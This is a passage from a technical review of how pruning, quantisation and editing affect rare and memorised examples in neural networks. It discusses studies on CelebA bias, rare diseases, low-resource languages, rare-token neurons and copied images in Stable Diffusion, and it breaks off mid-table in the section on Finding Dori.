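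A better measure of concentration would start from how much each unit contributes to the margin. Guo and colleagues count the features a model represents with a formula called the participation ratio, and a similar formula can count units:

effective number of units = (Σ |*c*ᵢ|)² / Σ *c*ᵢ²

where *c*ᵢ is the contribution of unit *i*, positive or negative. In the earlier network of 35 units, both the majority and the minority image score 35, despite their very different flip counts. The image that depends on a single unit scores 1. The score doesn't change when all the contributions grow or shrink together, so it isn't low merely because the margin is small. In a deep network, where contributions don't simply add up, an experimenter could compute it one layer at a time and compare rare examples with common ones.

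## What pruning and quantisation do to rare examples

Engineers often shrink a trained network so that it will run on a phone or a cheaper server. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, and quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Both change far more of the network than removing three channels does. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, has about 11 million weights, and pruning it to 90% sparsity leaves about 1.1 million nonzero weights. If rare examples are more fragile than common ones, compression should cause errors on them first.

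Most of the vision studies below use magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero. Engineers usually do this in steps during training so that the remaining weights can adapt. Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest of 2ᵇ allowed values, where *b* is the number of bits. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, these values are about 0.008 apart with eight bits and about 0.13 apart with four.

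### Images whose labels change

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for the images that compression affects most. They trained 30 networks for each setting to limit the effect of any single training run. For each test image, they compared the full networks' most common prediction with the pruned networks' most common prediction. If the two differ, the image is a pruning identified exemplar (PIE), whether or not either prediction is correct.

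The table gives their results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 50,000 test images. The last column counts the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average did.

| Compression | Average accuracy | PIEs | Classes affected, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 1,819 | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 2,193 | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 3,073 | 372 |
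| 90% removed | 72.60% | 5,136 | 637 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 2,019 | 58 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed point | 76.46% | 2,093 | 119 |

At 90% sparsity, average accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, but the usual label changed for 10% of the images. Relative to the average, more of the affected classes gained accuracy than lost it, but the losses were larger.

The smaller numbers in the table may be mostly noise. Hooker and colleagues counted a class as affected if the change passed a 5% significance test, which flags about 50 classes in 1,000 by chance. Storing weights with 16 bits hardly changes a network, yet it produced 2,019 PIEs, more than removing 30% of the weights did. Many of these are probably images on which the networks were nearly tied between two labels, so another 30 training runs could change the most common prediction. Comparing two sets of 30 uncompressed networks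 would show how many PIEs arise by chance. Chance can't easily explain the increase to 5,136.

PIEs were hard for the full networks too. They correctly classified only 26% of the images whose predicted label changed at 10% sparsity, and 40% of those whose label changed at 90%. Light pruning seems to affect only the most doubtful images, while heavier pruning also affects images that the network handles somewhat better, as one would expect if images with small margins change first.

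To find out what PIEs look like, the researchers asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without knowing which were PIEs.

| Property | PIEs | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or inadequate | 20% | 9% |
| Several objects | 59% | 40% |
| Class very similar to other classes | 44% | 9% |
| Abstract version of the object, such as a drawing | 6% | 3% |
| Blurred or otherwise corrupted | 14% | 14% |

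Few of these properties make an image rare. A photograph of a desk with a screen, a keyboard and a mouse is ordinary, but several labels fit it. D'souza, Hooker and colleagues point out that sensitivity to pruning identifies difficult examples but doesn't show why they are difficult. A list of PIEs therefore mixes atypical images with ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

A changed label can also be a correction. In CelebA, where the task was again to recognise blond hair, pruning to 90% changed the usual label of 3,229 test photographs, but average accuracy fell by only 0.66 points, or about 130 photographs. With two possible labels, every change either creates an error or corrects one, so corrections were probably almost as common as new errors. Deleting stored knowledge about rare people should mostly create errors, so this mixture suggests that pruning disturbed predictions that were close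 to 50/50.

Hooker and colleagues found that PIEs in CelebA were disproportionately photographs with uncommon attributes. Removing most of the weights does little harm to other examples, so they concluded that unpruned networks use most of their capacity to represent the PIEs. If they are right, rare examples are fragile because they need many weights, which is nearly the opposite of the claim by You and colleagues that a few units hold them.

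### Men and women with blond hair

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, measured the harm to particular groups in CelebA, where blond men make up less than 1% of the training set. They reported that after 95% pruning, the rate of false positives (people wrongly labelled blond) rose by 49.5% among men but only 6.3% among women. They took this as evidence that compression sacrifices accuracy on rare groups.

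But a false positive is a mistake about someone who isn't blond, and men who aren't blond make up 41% of the training set. The relevant figures for blond men are the false negatives. The pattern also looks different when all the relative changes are converted to percentage points.

| Group | Share of training set | Errors, full network | Relative increase | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
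| Non-blond woman | 44% | 4.12% | 6.3% | 0.3 |
| Non-blond man | 41% | 0.93% | 49.5% | 0.5 |
| Blond woman | 14% | 19.09% | 40.3% | 7.7 |
| Blond man | 1% | 62.65% | 8.4% | 5.3 |

Both blond groups lost much more accuracy than the two larger groups. Blond women lost more than blond men, even though the training set has 16 times as many blond women. Different starting accuracies don't explain this, because under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for Waterbirds, the right label's average lead fell by about 0.25 standard deviations for blond women and 0.14 for blond men.

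The pattern follows the hair-colour label more closely than the group. Blond is the less common label, and pruned networks seem to predict it less often. That lowers accuracy on blond-haired people in every group, and it can happen without the network losing information about any particular kind of person.

### Gradients and the decision boundary

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on where a network stores anything. They derive an upper limit on how much pruning can raise the average loss of a group *a*:

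*R*(*a*) ≤ ‖**g**ₐ‖ ‖Δ‖ + ½ λₐ ‖Δ‖² + smaller terms

Here Δ is the total change that pruning makes to the weights. **g**ₐ is the gradient of the group's average loss, and its length measures how steeply that loss can rise when the weights change slightly. λₐ is the largest curvature of the group's loss, which measures how quickly the slope can increase. Since the formula uses only the overall size of Δ, it gives the same limit whether the group depends on three units or on all of them.

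Small groups tend to have large gradients. At the end of training, the gradients of all the examples cancel out. In the earlier example of 950 ordinary photographs and 50 exceptions, the average gradient of the exceptions is therefore 19 times as large as that of the ordinary photographs. The proof covers only two groups, and with three or more, a small group's gradient need not be the largest.

Curvature depends partly on how close the examples are to the decision boundary, where the network switches from one label to another. In a network with two labels, each example contributes a term proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability of one of the labels. This product is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99, so an undecided example can add about 25 times as much curvature as a confident one, if other factors are equal.

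Tran and colleagues tested these ideas by training networks to predict ethnicity from the more than 20,000 face photographs in UTKFace. The White group made up 42% of the photographs and the group labelled "Others" 7%. As the researchers pruned more weights from a ResNet-18, accuracy on "Others" fell sharply, while accuracy on the White group held steady and even rose at high sparsity. "Others" also had a larger gradient norm and higher curvature before pruning. When the researchers repeated one group's photographs up to 20 times in the training set, that group's gradient norm shrank.

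Accuracy on the White group rose after pruning. Pruning adds no knowledge about faces, so the pruned network may have predicted the most common label more often. Because each group in this experiment was also a label, that shift would raise accuracy on the largest group and lower it on the smallest.

An upper limit doesn't show that the harm will occur, however, and in one of the same researchers' experiments, the accuracy gap between groups was smaller with heavier pruning. They trained a small network to predict ethnicity and compared its accuracy across age groups. The difference between the best and worst groups was 17.9 percentage points at 30% pruning and 13.4 at 90%, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

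The formula also can't explain everything by starting accuracy alone. Hooker and colleagues (2019) tested their ImageNet networks on artificially damaged images, and the full networks were almost equally accurate on two kinds of damage.

| Images | Full network | 90% pruned | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 76.7% | 72.6% | 4.1 |
| Altered contrast | 42.3% | 38.0% | 4.3 |
| Random black and white pixels | 42.2% | 25.3% | 16.9 |

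Pruning did about four times as much harm on the images with random pixels as on those with altered contrast. This shows that low accuracy alone is a poor predictor of what compression will damage. Margins could still explain the difference, because networks that are equally accurate on two sets of images can have different margins on them. The result is also relevant to the idea that a small change in the input should affect fragile cases first, since pruned networks were much more sensitive to one kind of change than to another.

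### How much sparsity a vision network can bear

Removing most of a network's weights doesn't always harm rare groups. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) trained ResNet-18 networks to predict all 40 CelebA attributes at once. They removed between 80% and 99.5% of the weights, with five runs at each setting. Average accuracy was 90.4% for the full networks and 91.5% with 99% of the weights removed. Bias hardly increased with up to 90% of the weights removed, rose slightly between 90% and 95%, and grew markedly beyond that.

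Iofinova and colleagues made two changes that probably helped. They removed the smallest weights across the whole network, whereas Hooker and colleagues had removed the same fraction of weights from every layer. They also trained for 100 passes through the data, compared with about 16 in the earlier CelebA experiments. Some of the harm that Hooker and colleagues attributed to compression may therefore have come from a crude pruning method or too little training.

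Their measure of bias isn't accuracy on rare groups, though. It is called bias amplification, and it asks whether a network exaggerates a link between an attribute and an identity such as gender:

bias amplification = (share of women among people the network labels blond) − (share of women among people who are blond)

Bias amplification can fall while accuracy on a rare group gets worse. The error rates from the 2020 study and the size of each group in the CelebA test set give a bias amplification of about 0.014 for the full network. At 95% sparsity it is close to zero, even though accuracy fell for both blond women and blond men. The pruned network mislabelled more non-blond men as blond, so men made up a more realistic share of the people it labelled blond. The work by Iofinova and colleagues shows that one kind of unfairness needn't grow at moderate sparsity, but it is weaker evidence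 that accuracy on rare groups doesn't fall.

When a network was trained on just one attribute, its bias was already high before pruning and changed little afterwards. For the attribute "oval face", bias amplification with respect to gender was about 0.15 in a full network trained on that attribute alone and 0.04 in one trained on all 40. Looking only at how much pruning changed the bias could therefore make the single-attribute network look safer, even though it was more biased to begin with.

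Several of their other results point to small margins. The share of uncertain predictions, defined as those with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, roughly doubled between the full networks and those at 99.5% sparsity. Most images whose predicted label changed already had uncertain predictions in the full network. Pruning also shifted predictions towards the more common value of each attribute. Full networks predicted the less common value 90% as often as it occurred, compared with 81% for the sparsest networks.

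Iofinova and colleagues then adjusted the cut-off score above which each network labels an attribute as present, using one cut-off per attribute for everyone. This almost eliminated bias amplification at up to 90% sparsity. Moving a cut-off doesn't restore any information to a network, so the bias it removed can't have come from losing the memory of rare examples.

### Rare diseases

Medical images provide a better test of rarity, because some diseases are thousands of times less common than others and the rare ones may be the most important to detect. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) covers two collections whose classes differ greatly in size. In the training set of chest X-rays, 44,625 images have the label "no finding" and 88 show pneumomediastinum, air trapped in the middle of the chest.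 In the set of skin photographs, 10,944 show ordinary moles and 203 show dermatofibroma, a harmless growth.

The researchers trained two kinds of network, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and pruned them in steps of 5% up to 95%. They compared four ways of choosing which weights to remove:

- L1 pruning removes the smallest weights.
- Random pruning ignores the size of the weights.
- SNIP keeps the weights to which the training loss is most sensitive.
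- GraSP keeps the weights that best preserve the gradients needed for further training.

They repeated every combination three times, for a total of 960 configurations. With all four methods, rare diseases generally lost a fifth of their score at lower sparsity than common diseases did, and had lost more than common diseases by 95% sparsity, though there were individual exceptions. SNIP reduced performance the least overall. L1 pruning worked well until performance suddenly collapsed at high sparsity, and random pruning quickly ruined performance on every class.

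Part of this pattern comes from how the networks were scored. Khalid and colleagues used average precision, which measures how well a network ranks the true cases of a disease above other images. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores roughly the proportion of images that show the disease, which in the test set is 0.38 for "no finding" but 0.003 for calcification of the aorta (55 of 21,081 images). If pruning left a network ranking images at random, its score for "no finding" could fall by at most 62%, while its score for the rare condition could fall by more than 99%. Relative losses would be larger for rare classes even if pruning had destroyed the network's knowledge of every class. This matters most for random pruning and for L1 pruning at 95%, where the networks had largely collapsed.

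The SNIP results are less open to this objection, because those networks still worked fairly well. SNIP and GraSP removed weights from networks that had trained only on ImageNet, and the researchers then trained the remaining weights on medical images. The removed weights had therefore never stored anything learned from an X-ray. If these networks still do worse on rare diseases, it can't be because pruning deleted information about those diseases. A smaller network seems to learn less about rare classes in the first place.

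Khalid and colleagues hypothesise that networks represent common diseases more redundantly, but they didn't measure this. The link with frequency held only for accuracy. They also tested whether pruned networks relied on the same parts of an image as before, and this depended mainly on the pruning method, with no consistent difference between rare and common diseases.

### Rare languages and rarely mentioned facts

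Language models learn from very unequal amounts of text in different languages. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation (2025)* measured how quantisation affects translation, using COMET, an automatic quality score. With one 4-bit method, Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.3 points when translating into English from French and 1.5 from Japanese, but 7.7 from Bengali and 9.7 from Malayalam. Languages with lower scores before quantisation generally lost more. The smallest model tested, with 1.7 billion weights, lost up to 5 points, while models with 32 and 70 billion weights rarely lost more than one.

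Rarity is hard to separate from other differences between languages. *Language-Conditional Dequantization (2026)* found that 3-bit quantisation did the most harm in languages with non-Latin scripts, including Chinese and Japanese, which are not rare on the internet. A correction trained after quantisation recovered 70–83% of the loss in Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean. In one model, a small correction shared by all the languages did about as well on average as a separate correction for each language. A correction that small is unlikely to contain a model's knowledge of several languages, so most of that knowledge probably survived quantisation.

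The choice of method also affects which languages quantisation harms most. Many methods use a sample of text to decide how to round the weights, and the sample is often in English. *Calibrating Beyond English (2026)* tested samples in other languages and found that the results changed considerably for one common method, GPTQ, and less for another, AWQ. If a different sample can reduce the harm to a language, the amount of training text isn't the only cause of that harm. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance (2025)* reports a contrary result for k-quantisation, a family of methods popular with people who run models on their own computers.

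For facts, the evidence conflicts more directly. Two studies from 2026 used PopQA, a set of questions about subjects whose Wikipedia pages differ in popularity. *Let the Gate Decide (2026)* took two models that look up some information in a separate memory and cut that memory to one bit per value. In both models, accuracy fell least on the most popular quarter of subjects. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression (2026)* compared 35 ways of quantising or pruning each of three models and found that obscure facts nearly always fared better relative to other facts. This advantage was smaller and less consistent on a second set of questions.

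The two studies may disagree partly because a model that rarely answers questions about obscure subjects correctly has few correct answers to lose under compression. The studies also differed in what they compressed, which was a lookup memory in one and ordinary weights in the other.

A wrong answer from a compressed model doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys? (2026)* found that uncompressed models encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but had more trouble recalling them when asked directly. Quantisation might make recall harder without erasing the fact. *Saying, Not Knowing (2026)* found that heavily quantised small models could still write rare words but could no longer define them. Larger models were more robust.

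### Why removing small weights hurts rare examples

These results are hard to reconcile with the Waterbirds experiments, in which You et al. found critical units among those with the largest weights. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, so if a few units with large weights hold the rare examples, it should barely affect those examples.

Removing critical units from the Waterbirds network mainly lowered accuracy on training photographs, while the compression studies measured accuracy on new ones. This difference explains part of the conflict between the studies. It also makes damage from pruning poor evidence for or against units that hold memorised examples.

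Another possibility is that magnitude pruning does damage the large units, because it usually removes individual weights rather than whole channels, and a large channel can consist of many small weights. Suppose two channels have 2,304 weights each, and size is measured as the square root of the sum of squared weights. In the first channel, every weight is 0.02, which gives a size of 0.96. In the second, 23 weights are 0.15 and the rest are zero, which gives 0.72. Removing every weight below 0.05 erases the first channel, although it is larger, and leaves the second intact.

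That example is extreme, and with more typical weights the effect is modest. Suppose the weights in each channel follow a bell curve around zero, and a few large channels have twice the usual spread. Removing the smallest 90% of all the weights then affects the channels as follows:

| Channel | Weights removed | Share of the sum of squares removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 56% |
| Twice the usual spread | 59% | 12% |

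The large channels lose more than half of their weights but keep most of their strength. Pruning whole channels by size would remove only the small ones and leave the large ones intact. If that harms rare groups as much as pruning individual weights does, damage to large channels can't explain the harm.

Small margins explain the results more easily. Suppose pruning deletes 10,000 weak contributions to an image's margin, each adding or subtracting 0.01 at random. The deletions mostly cancel out, but they still typically change the margin by 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. An image with a margin of 1 changes label about 16% of the time, and one with a margin of 5 almost never does. No single contribution matters, and the two images may be spread over the same units. This also fits the medical study, where rare classes suffered under all four methods, including random pruning, since almost any disturbance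 can change the label of an image with a small margin.

The small weights may also store the rare examples themselves, as in the earlier linear model by Sagawa and colleagues. With 10,000 noise features, that model's weights for the exceptions are typically about 0.12, well below those on the background and the bird, so magnitude pruning would remove them first. A typical exception's margin would then fall from 1 to −0.37, changing its predicted label, while a typical ordinary photograph would keep its margin of 1.29. Pruning would affect rare training examples first in this model because it stores them across many small weights rather than in a few critical units.

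*The Multilingual Quantization Tax (2026)* suggests a similar division in language models, with training concentrating the processing of well-represented languages in a few very large weights while less common languages rely on many smaller ones. This is only a hypothesis to explain why quantisation sometimes harms a model's main languages at least as much as others.

Lost redundancy is another possible explanation. If a network has fewer copies of the evidence for a rare class, pruning is more likely to remove all of them, as the earlier survival arithmetic showed. None of the compression studies counted copies or compared examples with equal margins, so they can't distinguish lost redundancy from small margins.

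Limited capacity may matter more than the number of copies. *Preserving rare-item recall under a storage budget (2026)* compared two ways of shrinking recommendation systems, which represent each film, game or song as a list of numbers. The first kept the whole list but stored each number in four bits, while the second kept full precision but shortened the list. The table shows how well each retrieved relevant items, as a percentage of the original system's performance.

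| Version | Most popular tenth of items | Rarest half |
|---|---|---|
| Four-bit numbers | 86–107% | 86–107%, where the original retrieved at least 1% |
| Shorter lists, full precision | 85–100% | at most 27.5%, except 36–75% on one dataset |

Rare items survived low numerical precision but were lost when the network had too few dimensions. This agrees with the toy models of superposition, in which narrower networks leave out the rarest features first. Hooker and colleagues also found that quantisation affected fewer ImageNet classes than heavy pruning did. *Saying, Not Knowing* cites a comparison of six small language models in which 4-bit quantisation reduced accuracy by at most 5.6%, while removing 75% of the weights reduced it by up to 48%. If the original models stored each weight with 16 bits, as is usual, 4-bit quantisation saved 75% of the memory, at least as much as removing 75%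 of the weights did.

### Checking a compressed model before using it

Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a compressed model is safe to use. In the 2020 CelebA experiment, 95% pruning lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points and accuracy on blond women by 7.7. Someone deploying such a model should measure every important group before and after compression, and report false positives and false negatives separately, because they can affect different people. They should also give the number of errors behind any relative change. The 5.3-point loss for blond men amounts to nine or ten of the 180 photographs of blond men in the test set, so comparing one pruned network with one unpruned network would be weak evidence.

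When group labels are missing, as they often are, Hooker and colleagues recommend asking people to inspect the images on which full and compressed networks disagree. This requires training many networks. An approach by Iofinova and colleagues takes less compute because it uses only the full network. They ranked images by how uncertain the full network was about them and supplied the correct answers for the most uncertain 5%, which reduced average bias amplification in the 99.5% sparse networks by 23%. Neither approach will find a rare group that is absent from the test data, so tests of a language model need to cover each language its users speak and include questions about obscure subjects as well as famous ones.

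## Rare words, repeated text and copied images in generative models

Models that generate text or images sometimes reproduce part of their training data almost exactly. Researchers call this memorisation too, even though the copied material has often appeared many times in the training data, as famous quotations and widely reposted product photographs do. *Finding NeMo* found no copied images in two image generators whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data, although later work found some in one of them.

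A repeated image can still count as memorised in the with-and-without sense, because a model trained on none of the copies couldn't produce it. But if networks store common examples across many units, they should store a repeated image that way too. Copied text and images can therefore help show whether memories are concentrated in a few units, but they are less useful for showing whether rarity causes that concentration. Rare words are a closer match to the rare photographs in earlier experiments.

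### Neurons with a large effect on rare words

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next, and its loss is low when the actual next token had a high probability. In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) measured how much each neuron in the last feed-forward layer affects the loss on rare tokens. This is the last layer of ordinary neurons before the model computes its probabilities. They worked mainly with Pythia, a family of open models.

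Instead of setting a neuron's output to zero, they fixed it at its average. If **x** is the model's final internal state, *n*ᵢ is the output of neuron *i*, *n̄*ᵢ is its average output and **w**ᵢ contains its outgoing weights, the altered state is

**x̃** = **x** + (*n̄*ᵢ − *n*ᵢ) **w**ᵢ

The neuron's influence is the average size of the resulting change in loss:

influence(*i*) = average over tokens of | loss with **x** − loss with **x̃** |

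The researchers used a sample of 25,088 tokens of web text. They counted a token as rare if it was in the less frequent half of the distribution, and kept only correctly spelled English words. They then ranked the neurons by influence.

In one layer of Pythia-410M, a model with about 410 million weights, 87.4% of the 4,096 neurons had very little influence. A more influential group followed a power law, with influence falling steadily by rank. The top 1.7%, about 70 neurons, had even more influence than the power law predicted. Liu and colleagues call these top neurons the plateau, which was absent early in training and developed gradually. Some of the influential neurons made rare tokens more likely, and others made them less likely.

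The same researchers compared rare tokens with common ones in a later paper, *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025). They tested several sizes of Pythia and of GPT-2, an older family of models, and used a stricter cut-off for rare tokens, counting only those below the 15th percentile of frequency. The plateau, now about 1% of the neurons, appeared for rare tokens in every model. For common tokens, influence followed the power law even among the most influential neurons. The result doesn't cover the very rarest tokens, which the researchers left out because their behaviour was inconsistent.

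This is some of the best evidence that networks treat rare and common items differently, because it compares them within one model and the ranking of neurons by influence differs in shape as well as overall level. The same change in a token's score affects the loss more when the token's probability is low. This could make every neuron look more influential on rare tokens, but it wouldn't by itself produce a separate group of neurons at the top of the ranking.

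But a plateau can appear even if the neurons store no rare words. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of all rare tokens by the same small amount *b*, and the model gives those tokens a combined probability of 5%. When the next token is rare, the neuron lowers the loss by about 0.95*b*. When the next token is common, it raises the loss by only about 0.05*b*. The neuron therefore changes the loss about 19 times as much on rare tokens, even though it only shifts their combined probability and holds no information about any particular word.

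This possibility is realistic because Stolfo et al. (2024), whose work Liu and colleagues built on, had already found neurons that adjust the scores of tokens according to their frequency. The small number of neurons also supports it, since Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens includes thousands of rare ones, and 70 neurons are too few to reserve one for each. The published influence scores are averages over many tokens, so they hide the difference between a neuron that matters slightly to every rare word and one that matters greatly to a few. Measuring each neuron's effect on each word separately would show which kind the plateau contains.

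### Acting together without a single location

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the plateau neurons' activity is coordinated. They counted how many independent patterns were needed to account for 95% of the variation in the neurons' activity, and divided this by the number of neurons, so a lower ratio means more coordination. The ratio was 0.72 to 0.81 for plateau neurons and 0.82 to 0.90 for random ones. The plateau neurons were therefore more coordinated than random neurons, but much of their activity was still independent.

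The researchers conclude that the neurons are "spatially distributed" and don't form a separate module. In the terms used here, this would still be concentration, since a small share of the neurons has most of the influence.

The evidence for concentration is stronger than the evidence for scattering. Liu and colleagues computed a modularity score, which is high when neurons divide into groups that are active together. The score doesn't measure physical distance, which has no meaning within a layer because renumbering the neurons changes nothing. Plateau neurons scored 1.5 to 2.5 times as high as random ones in all five models, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. If there were no real difference and the models were independent, plateau neurons would score higher in all five only about 3% of the time. The results therefore lean towards some clustering. Because the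 researchers examined only the final feed-forward layer, they couldn't tell whether the neurons that matter to rare words are scattered across different layers.

They found better evidence against a separate pathway to these neurons for rare words, which seem to reach them through the same connections as other words. Attention heads carry information from earlier words to the current position. The heads in the last two layers distributed their attention in much the same way for rare and common tokens, with a correlation of 0.89. Removing the most influential head changed the activity of the plateau neurons no more than removing a random one did, whereas removing all the heads in a layer reduced it by 45–50%.

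### Testing the methods that search for memorised text

Other researchers have looked for the units behind a single memorised passage, which is closer to asking where a model stores one example. For that, they need a search method they can trust. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested several such methods in two ways:

- **Planted information:** They trained a new piece of information into a small, known set of weights, then checked whether each method found those weights.
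- **Deletion:** They used each method to choose neurons for a passage that the model had memorised during its original training, then removed those neurons and measured how well the model could still recite the passage.

Chang and colleagues list four models for the planting test, the largest with 6.9 billion weights. According to *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that summarises the results, three methods located information well. One, integrated gradients, adds up how sensitive the output is to a neuron as its activity rises from zero. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, learn which neurons to remove. Methods that did well in one test tended to do well in the other.

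None of the methods could erase one passage without damaging the model's memory of others. The neurons the methods located for one passage also mattered to other memorised passages.

The two tests answer different questions. In the planting test, the researchers put the information into a few weights themselves, so success shows that a method can find a concentrated memory if there is one. Only the deletion test involves memories that formed naturally, and there the units seem to be shared. Superposition would produce this kind of sharing, with several memories using overlapping sets of units. A search can therefore find a short list of units that matter to a passage even though none of them is reserved for it. (*Memorization Sinks* takes a different approach, isolating memories during training instead of searching for them afterwards.)

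### Separating shared and individual directions

If memories share units, it may be easier to separate them by direction, meaning a pattern of changes to many weights at once. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) used loss curvature to find which directions many inputs depend on and which only a few do.

Earlier studies had found that the loss has high curvature around memorised examples, since even a small change to the weights can spoil an exact memory. Merullo and colleagues pointed out that averaging over many examples reverses this pattern, because a direction in weight space can be crucial to one memory but unused by the other examples. Suppose all 1,000 examples in a dataset use one direction, each with a curvature of 1, and only one example uses a second direction, with a curvature of 100. The average curvature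 is 1 in the first direction but only 0.1 in the second.

For each weight matrix *W*, the researchers estimated average curvature from two tables of statistics, which they collected from about 20 million tokens:

*A* = average of **a** **a**ᵀ

*G* = average of **g** **g**ᵀ

where **a** is the input to the matrix and **g** is the gradient of the loss at its output. The eigenvectors **v**ⱼ of *A* are the main patterns in the input, and the eigenvectors **u**ᵢ of *G* are the main patterns in the gradient. Each pair of patterns defines one component of the matrix:

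size of component = **u**ᵢᵀ *W* **v**ⱼ

curvature of component = λᵢ μⱼ

where λᵢ and μⱼ are the eigenvalues belonging to **u**ᵢ and **v**ⱼ. Merullo and colleagues sorted the components by curvature, kept the highest until they had 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this in three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with seven billion weights. Since each component usually involves many units, the edit can remove directions without removing whole neurons.

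After the edit, the model completed 3.4% of a set of memorised training passages word for word, down from 99.9%. Its recall of famous historical quotations fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. It also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 19.0 to 22.8.

For comparison, the researchers tried BalancedSubnet, a method that uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to remove. It reduced recall of the training passages almost as much, to 6.0%, but the model still recited 60% of the quotations. A search aimed at one collection of texts can therefore leave other memories largely intact. The researchers also tried a simpler edit that discarded the smaller singular directions of the weight matrices, without using data to choose them. It did about as well on both collections in this model, so curvature wasn't essential to the result. In a smaller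 model with one billion weights, the simpler edit was less effective on the quotations.

### What disappeared with the memorised text

The edit also weakened other abilities, some much more than others. The table gives each score after the edit as a percentage of the original.

| Task | Score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
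| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In a word problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote out the same correct reasoning as the original but then gave the sum of 20, 80 and 160 as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model memorised such sums or calculates them using directions that few other tasks need.

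Accuracy fell more for rarer kinds of fact. It changed by only a few percentage points for the most common kinds, such as a country's largest city, but fell by as much as 78% of its original value for the least common, such as the head of a company. The researchers ranked the kinds of fact using a stand-in for frequency from an earlier OLMo model, so the order is approximate. Questions about company heads may also be hard for reasons other than rarity.

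These results support part of the storage claim. The edit damaged rare facts far more than common ones, so the model can't be using exactly the same directions for both. The method partly guarantees this result, because it removes directions with low average curvature, and directions that few inputs use tend to have low average curvature. But it doesn't guarantee that common facts and logical reasoning would survive so well.

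The separation was also far from complete. At one layer, the lower half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, and the top tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text, but both groups were active for both kinds. These results don't show that a memory occupies only a few units, and Merullo and colleagues think memorisation is probably highly distributed.

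They also tested the method on an image classifier, where memorisation is easier to define. They trained the network with wrong labels on 10% of its photographs, then edited two of its 12 layers. After the edit, the network gave the memorised wrong label to 3.5% of the mislabelled photographs, down from 81.6%, and the true label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Before the edit, the network must have kept enough general information to recognise most of the mislabelled objects, even though it was labelling them wrongly.

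### Copied images that depend on a few neurons

The most direct dispute about where models store memories concerns Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Cross-attention layers guide this process using a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt. Changing the starting noise produces a different picture for an ordinary prompt, but nearly the same picture for a memorised one.

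*Finding NeMo* introduced a search method, called NeMo, that makes use of this difference. The researchers first measured how similar the model's initial denoising steps were when it started from different noise. They counted a prompt as memorised if the similarity was well above the usual level. For each memorised prompt, they then searched certain cross-attention layers as follows:

1. Compare each neuron's activity on the prompt with its normal activity, and switch off those more than five standard deviations from their average.
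2. If the similarity is still too high, lower the threshold and switch off more neurons, including the most active ones in each layer. Repeat until the similarity is no longer unusual.
3. Switch the neurons back on, first layer by layer and then one at a time, and keep off only those needed to prevent the copying.

For prompts that produced exact copies, the median number of neurons was four. Switching them off reduced the similarity between the generated and original images from 0.83 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 means identical. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers reduced it only to 0.80. Five or fewer neurons were enough for two thirds of the exact copies, and a single neuron was enough for 28 prompts. Switching off up to 750 of the neurons had little effect on the quality of other images.

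Copies that reproduced only a template, such as the same phone case with different designs, tended to depend on more neurons. About 30% of them depended on five or fewer, but about a third depended on 50 or more.

Some of the neurons weren't specific to one image either. Two of them, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the prompts that produced exact copies. A neuron that helps produce many podcast covers can't be the only place where any one of them is stored.

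A single neuron is also too small to contain a detailed picture. In the first of these layers, each neuron has 768 incoming weights and 320 outgoing ones, whereas Stable Diffusion v1.4 describes a standard image with 16,384 numbers before converting it into pixels. The NeMo paper says that the neurons trigger the copying and other parts of the network carry it out, so its main finding, that a few neurons are "responsible" for memorisation, doesn't show where the model keeps the image.

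### Producing the same images from other inputs

Several of the same researchers later challenged the idea that these memories are local. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could still produce an image after they removed the units linked to the image's original prompt. They tested NeMo and a second method, Wanda, which removes individual weights from a different type of layer.

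They adjusted the embedding of the original prompt directly instead of trying new prompts in words. For each image, they used 50 steps of gradient descent to find an embedding from which the pruned model could better reconstruct the memorised image. The table shows how many images the model copied closely in at least one of ten attempts.

| Model | Original prompt | Adjusted embedding |
|---|---|---|
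| Before pruning | 98% | – |
| After NeMo | 20% | 99% |
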